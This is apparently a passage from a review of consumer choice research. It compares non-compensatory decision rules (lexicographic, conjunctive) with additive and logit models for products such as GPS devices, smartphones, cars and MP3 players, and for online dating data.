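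Handheld GPS devices were fairly new to the participants, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setting to favour non-compensatory models. The second essay of Dzyabura's thesis tests cars, which are more familiar and more complicated. In an American carmaker's web survey, 872 people answered questions about cars with 53 feature levels, and non-compensatory rules again predicted later answers better than compensatory ones. Some of the questions were chosen to identify non-compensatory rules, which may have given those rules an advantage.

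### Ranking phones and computers

Yee and colleagues tested a lexicographic model that uses single feature levels instead of whole features. Each step only breaks ties left by earlier steps, so a person might first rank all flip phones ahead of the others, then rank phones that cost 499 dollars last within each group. The 339 students who ranked smartphones in the main experiment later ranked two new sets of four. Yee and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which 201 people rated 16 computers described by 13 yes-or-no features, then rated four more.

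| Prediction for new products | Lexicographic | Additive, unrestricted | Additive, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones: pairs in the right order | 74.5% | 74.3% | about 70% |
| Smartphones: favourite of four | 59.7% | 54.9% | about 49% |
| Computers: pairs in the right order | 79.0% | 82.7% | 66.4% |
| Computers: favourite of four | 68.6% | 69.2% | 55.2% |

Random guessing would get 50 per cent of the pairs and 25 per cent of the favourites right. The lexicographic model predicted better than the capped additive model in every comparison, but better than the unrestricted additive model only for smartphone favourites. It did worse than the unrestricted model on computer pairs, and on computer favourites it was right for one fewer person out of 201. For individual people, it predicted the order of pairs at least as well as the unrestricted model for 49 per cent of the smartphone students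 and 62 per cent of the computer participants. The capped model's poor results again suggest that a few features dominate, but they do not show that people went through the features in order.

These experiments also test the idea that people rely on simple rules when they screen. Some students ranked all 32 phones. Others first marked the phones they would consider, between six and seven on average, and ranked only those. The lexicographic model predicted pairs better than the capped additive model for 62 per cent of the students who ranked everything but only 50 per cent of those who screened first, and its average advantage disappeared in the second group. Showing a further group 16 phones instead of 32 made no difference, although earlier research on choice had found that people use simple rules more when they have more options.

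The amount of data may be part of the explanation. A full ranking of 32 phones gives 496 ordered pairs, while screening and then ranking gave 183 on average, and the lexicographic model predicts much less accurately with less information. Ranking 32 phones is also tedious, which may have led students to order them in a simple way. The results don't support the claim that non-compensatory models have their greatest advantage in screening.

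The estimated orders do contain something close to a cutoff. For 49 per cent of the students, the price of 499 dollars was among the first three criteria, as a reason to put a phone last. No other price or feature appeared as often. A flip design was among the first three criteria for about 30 per cent, and a small size for about as many, both as reasons to rank a phone higher. Since a phone either flips or doesn't, putting flip phones first is the same as putting the others last, so the model can't show whether students who did this wanted a flip phone or were avoiding the other kind.

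Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, found less support for the same kind of lexicographic model. In an online study with a rating task and a ranking task, it was less accurate overall than a standard additive model on answers held back from estimation, although it was more accurate for a considerable minority of participants. It predicted rankings better than it predicted ratings. The researchers conclude that the lexicographic method won't replace the standard tools but can help researchers study how people and situations differ.

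The results are more consistent than the different winners suggest. In each test, an additive model without a cap predicts the average person about as well as the lexicographic model or better, but the lexicographic model predicts many individuals better. For some of them, it would do so by chance. With only two sets of four phones to predict, a small difference in one ranking decides which model predicts a student better.

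### The 2009 review

Hauser and colleagues compared fifteen studies. Three only observed how people decide. In one of these, 89 per cent of people choosing air conditioners screened out some options. In the other two, 76 and 86 per cent of people judging cars used simple or non-compensatory rules. The remaining twelve studies compared a non-compensatory model with an additive one.

| Result against an ordinary additive model or logit | Products |
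|---|---|
| About equal | Batteries, mobile phones, smartphones, a supermarket product, computers (three studies) |
| Better | Cameras, GPS devices |
| Better fit to the data used for estimation | Documentaries, rental cars |
| Better on a criterion for selecting models | MBA admissions |

The non-compensatory model did about as well as the additive one in seven of the twelve comparisons. The best non-compensatory model beat the q-compensatory model in all four studies that included one (GPS devices, mobile phones, smartphones and one of the computer studies). A result counted as equal can still include a small loss for the non-compensatory model. In the computer study by Yee and colleagues, for example, the unrestricted additive model ordered significantly more pairs correctly.

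The better results are also less solid than they look. A model with cutoffs and weights has more parameters than one with weights alone, so its better fit to the data on rental cars and documentaries is unsurprising. In Wamhoff and Baumgartner's re-estimation of the camera data, a large gain in fit yielded only about eight more correct predictions out of 604. Only the GPS study found a clear lead in predictions for new products, and the lead was clear on one measure but small on the other. Hauser was an author of five of the fifteen studies, including the GPS study, so tests by independent researchers such as Dieckmann and colleagues deserve more weight.

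Hauser and colleagues warn against comparing the studies too closely, because researchers used different measures and some tested their models against weak benchmarks. If people consider 20 per cent of the products, predicting that they consider none is right 80 per cent of the time. Randomly guessing that they consider 20 per cent of the products is right 68 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model with a hit rate of 75 per cent therefore does better than random guessing but worse than predicting that people consider nothing.

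Hauser and colleagues expect conditions such as many products, many features and an early stage of the decision to favour simple rules, mostly on the basis of research on how people search and decide. The predictive results match these expectations only loosely. The additive model predicted competitively for batteries with six attributes, as expected, but also for computers with 13 features. It did worse than the non-compensatory model for GPS devices with 16 features that were new to most participants. The non-compensatory model also did better for cameras, a fairly simple choice with six options and seven attributes. Hauser and colleagues conclude in their review that complex decisions favour non-compensatory rules, but that these rules often predict well in simple decisions too.

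It also doesn't seem to matter much whether researchers observed consideration directly. Where they did, the non-compensatory model performed as well as the compensatory one for batteries and mobile phones, and better for GPS devices. Consideration data show more clearly which products people rule out, but they can't distinguish a price limit from a large enough penalty for a high price.

### Online dating

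All these tests rely on hypothetical products or prizes. Online dating sites provide field data on both stages of a decision, because they log which profiles users open and whom they write to. The sociologist Elizabeth Bruch and colleagues published an analysis of such data in 2016. According to Global Dating Insights' *Study Proves That Many Cliches About Men, Women & Online Dating Are True*, it covered 1.1 million browsing and writing decisions by 1855 users in the New York and New Jersey area, or almost 600 per person, compared with 14 in the camera experiment.

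The model allows people to use different rules at different stages, and different criteria for browsing and for writing (Institute for Social Research, *Mining big data for Cupid’s arrows*). The researchers found that people first screen quickly for obvious mismatches and then spend more time on the rest (Michigan IT, *First date?*, 2017).

This is better evidence for a separate screening stage than most choice data can give, because the analyst doesn't have to guess which profiles a user looked at. But a user sees more information after opening a profile, and writing to someone takes effort and risks rejection, so a user who weighs attributes the same way at both stages could still appear to change criteria. Users may also not have noticed some of the profiles they didn't open. The data are most informative about firm limits, such as an age beyond which a user opens almost no profiles, however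 attractive they are otherwise.

### When the choice of rule changes a decision

Models that predict almost equally well can lead to very different recommendations. Dzyabura used the GPS estimates to simulate what would happen if a manufacturer changed a device and raised its price by 50 dollars. When the change was from the Magellan brand to Garmin, the disjunctions-of-conjunctions model predicted that more people would consider the device, while the additive model predicted that fewer would.

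The reason is that the two models represent brand differently. In the additive model, 54 per cent of people have a slight preference for Magellan. In the other model, brand matters to only 12 per cent, but 82 per cent of those insist on Garmin. The switch makes the device eligible for about 10 per cent of people, rules it out for about 2 per cent and makes no difference to the rest. In a second example, adding an extra bright display raised consideration by 11 per cent in the additive model but by only 2 per cent in the other, because many people who insisted on a bright display also refused the higher price. No manufacturer tried these changes, so we don't know which model was right.

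In *Exploring Product Solution Differences Due to Choice Model Selection*, Shin and Ferguson tested the design advice from two choice models on 200 simulated car buyers whose decision rules they knew. Of these buyers, 160 ruled out cars with the wrong transmission, cars without a sunroof, or both, and then chose the remaining car with the highest utility. The other 40 weighed all the attributes. Each buyer chose from 16 sets of four cars and could also buy none. Shin and Ferguson fitted Gilbride and Allenby's conjunctive model and a logit with separate part-worths for each buyer, and used each model to design the car it predicted would win the largest share against three competitors.

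| | Best single car: true share | Shortfall | Best pair of cars: true share | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design based on the buyers' true preferences | 37.1% | – | 54.2% | – |
| Design based on the logit | 35.9% | 3.2% | 47.8% | 11.8% |
| Design based on the conjunctive model | 29.2% | 21.3% | 45.6% | 15.9% |

The logit did better even though most of the buyers used a conjunctive rule, and it also predicted more of the held-back choices, 72.8 per cent against 69.2. The designs from both models were automatic cars with a sunroof, so both met the buyers' requirements. The conjunctive model did worse on the less important attributes. It has to estimate cutoffs as well as weights, and its cutoffs were noisy. For example, it estimated a price cutoff for about 12 per cent of buyers, although none of them screened on price. This is one artificial data set, and the two models also differ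 in other ways, so the result shows only that using the true rule does not guarantee a better design.

Each model greatly overestimated the share of buyers that its own best car would win. The logit predicted 52.4 per cent, against a true 35.9 per cent, and the conjunctive model predicted 41.3 per cent, against a true 29.2 per cent. Shin and Ferguson point out that these gaps depend on settings such as the scale of the random term, but a manager could still lose a lot of money by planning production around either forecast.

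The exercise was repeated with 205 real people, who each made 12 choices among four MP3 players or none. Nobody knows these people's true decision rules, so the designs can only be judged using the models themselves.

| Design for MP3 players | Share predicted by the logit | Share predicted by the conjunctive model |
|---|---|---|
| One player, designed with the logit | 33.8% | 25.5% |
| One player, designed with the conjunctive model | 20.8% | 29.5% |
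| Two players, designed with the logit | 50.3% | 42.0% |
| Two players, designed with the conjunctive model | 32.5% | 45.9% |

The logit is the safer choice here, because a company that designs with it loses about four percentage points if the conjunctive model is right. A company that designs with the conjunctive model loses 13 points on one player and 18 on two if the logit is right. Shin and Ferguson describe the two-player designs as quite similar. The designs differ mainly in input method, screen size and colour, but by the logit's estimates those differences matter a great deal.

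Shin and Ferguson also checked whether people would screen the designs out, using 332 hypothetical combinations of conjunctive and disjunctive conditions together with the levels that each person had chosen at least once. At least one of the two players designed with the logit passed in 65.7 per cent of cases, compared with 66.7 per cent for the conjunctive model's pair and a maximum of 72.7 per cent for any pair. The logit designs were almost no more likely to be rejected than the conjunctive model's, because large part-worths kept out levels that people avoided.

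The GPS and MP3 examples differ in what the company wants to know. A company looking for the best overall product tends to choose feature levels that most people like, and these pass most people's tests under either model. The choice of rule matters more when a company is considering a change to one feature, such as the brand of a GPS device, that a small group insists on and everyone else barely notices. An additive model spreads that group's strong preference over the whole market, or offsets it with many weak preferences in the other direction.
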